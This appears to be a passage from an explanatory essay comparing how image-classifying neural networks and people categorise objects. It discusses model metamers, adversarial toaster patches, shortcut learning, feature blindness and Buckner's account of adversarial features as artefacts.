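Twenty-two people sorted metamers from five networks into 16 categories. They recognized those from early layers fairly well, but for the last layers their accuracy fell almost to the level expected from guessing, about 6%. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise. Five more models with larger training sets gave similar results, and so did networks trained without labels.

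Texture bias doesn't explain the failure, because training on stylized photographs didn't make the metamers easier to recognize. Adversarial training helped a lot, though late-layer metamers remained harder to recognize than ordinary photographs.

A network has to discard some information to treat two views of the same dog as alike. Feather and colleagues allowed for this by asking only whether people could name the metamer's category, not whether it looked identical to the photograph. The test is still severe in one respect, because it starts from noise and searches among pictures unlike anything in the training set, which training hasn't prepared the network to handle.

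Much of what each network discards also seems to be specific to that network. Other networks tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognize. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that pictures matched to several CNNs at once can look natural and recognizable, even when the match is in late layers. Dujmović found that agreement among ten networks didn't help people, but those patterns only had to produce the same label in each network. A metamer has to reproduce a whole layer of activations, which probably restricts the picture far more.

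A model that resists adversarial examples doesn't necessarily have recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust to small changes, and one version's metamers were much more recognizable than the other's. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) treats large changes that don't change a model's answer as a separate kind of attack, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also protects against large changes of this kind.

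### A banana with a sticker beside it

Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Someone who notices the toaster sticker can report a banana with a sticker beside it, and might add that the sticker looks a little like a toaster. A classifier limited to one label per picture cannot give that answer. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's more general warning that a system's performance on a task may not show its underlying competence, because people and machines are often given different forms of the task.

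This explains a good deal about written words, since CLIP's representation of the labelled apple still contained the apple.

Being forced to choose one label explains less about computed patches. There is no toaster on the table, so a classifier that could list several objects would still be wrong to include one. Object detectors can list everything they find, but patches have made them miss objects elsewhere in the scene. Vision-language models can answer in full sentences, and patches still change their answers. A forced choice also can't account for the 52% and 85.3% in Veerabadran's experiment, where people and the network had the same options, or for metamers, which match inside the network before it produces any label.

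Time to think isn't the whole explanation either. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) studied which individual images are difficult for people and for networks, and their conclusion is the paper's title: *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*.

A direct test would be to show people and models the same patched photographs, ask them to list everything in the picture, and then ask for a single name. If a model listed a banana and a sticker but then named only "toaster", the error would come from having to choose one label. If it also listed a toaster, the error would come from how it represents the image.

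### Human categories are statistical too

People also rely on regularities they couldn't put into words. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to complex statistics of natural images. They doubt that similar wiring is the reason, because image changes computed on two very different kinds of network both influenced people. According to *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance*, researchers have successfully described much of what people see away from the centre of gaze using summary statistics that keep little or no information about position. These statistics resemble the pooled features of a CNN.

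The 2020 paper on shortcut learning by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. It describes shortcuts taken by animals and students as well as by networks. In one example, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of the walls, but were smelling the paint. On this view, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows is taking a similar shortcut.

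People don't always adopt the cue that predicts best. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and CNNs to sort unfamiliar objects. People focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those predicted the category better. Malhotra's team suggests that people's preference for shape may come from constraints on how they see and think, whereas a network's comes from its training data. If so, people avoid some shortcuts because they are bad at learning them, not because they understand that the cue is irrelevant.

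### What would grouping by meaning require?

The word "meaning" covers several abilities, and a model could have one without the others. The least demanding is to ignore the right differences. If T is any change that leaves the category the same, such as moving the banana or putting a sticker beside it, a classifier f should satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x)

A model should also give a different answer when the category changes. A model fooled by a patch is responding to something it should ignore, while one fooled by a metamer is ignoring differences that matter. A model that relies on statistics could still meet this requirement if it were trained on the right variety of pictures, without any other information about bananas.

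People also know what things are for and what they are made of. They know that a picture of a toaster can't heat bread and that a rubber duck isn't a duck, however well its outline matches. *Visual categorisation of images of familiar objects based on their authenticity* suggests that texture may be particularly important when people judge whether an object is genuine. Texture can therefore contribute to this knowledge. The surface of a wax banana, for example, may be the best visible evidence that it isn't edible. The experiments with fooling images and metamers don't measure this kind of knowledge.

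People can also discount a cue. Someone who knows that the toaster-like pattern is printed on paper can stop treating it as evidence of a toaster. An ordinary classifier adds the sticker's evidence to the rest, because it has no step for checking where evidence came from. PatchCleanser achieves a similar effect by trying masks in every position, without identifying anything as a sticker. People don't always succeed in discounting a cue either. In the cue-conflict experiments, they still leaned towards shape when the researchers told them to ignore it.

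### Useful artefacts

A cue that misleads a model may still be useful. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that researchers have been too quick to classify the features behind adversarial examples as either noise or real properties of objects. Some may be artefacts, which arise from the way a system processes its input but still carry information about the world.

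A lens flare is an artefact that helps to show where the sun is, although the glowing disc it adds to the photograph was not in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is another example. When engineers approximate a sudden step in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the step. The overshoot shows accurately where the step is but gives the wrong height. A feature in a network might likewise help it to find toasters in ordinary photographs but mislead it about a sticker.

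Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares are usually flaws, but the director J.J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film.

Buckner proposes intervening as one test of whether a feature is an artefact. Sunlight flickering through the trees of a German forest used to give Buckner visual migraines, whose jagged pattern reliably indicated that forest. Medicine could remove the pattern without changing the trees, which shows that it was not a property of the forest. Another test is whether very different methods find the same feature, since an artefact of one method should disappear under others.

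The argument depends heavily on the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, and Buckner reads the replies to it as largely confirming the result. Nakkiran's examples, which taught new networks nothing useful, show that some adversarial examples are just bugs, so artefacts can't explain all of them. It is also hard to identify real features by comparing methods. The toaster patch worked on five networks, but all of them were CNNs trained on ImageNet and could easily share an artefact, so this doesn't show that the patch contains a real feature of toasters.
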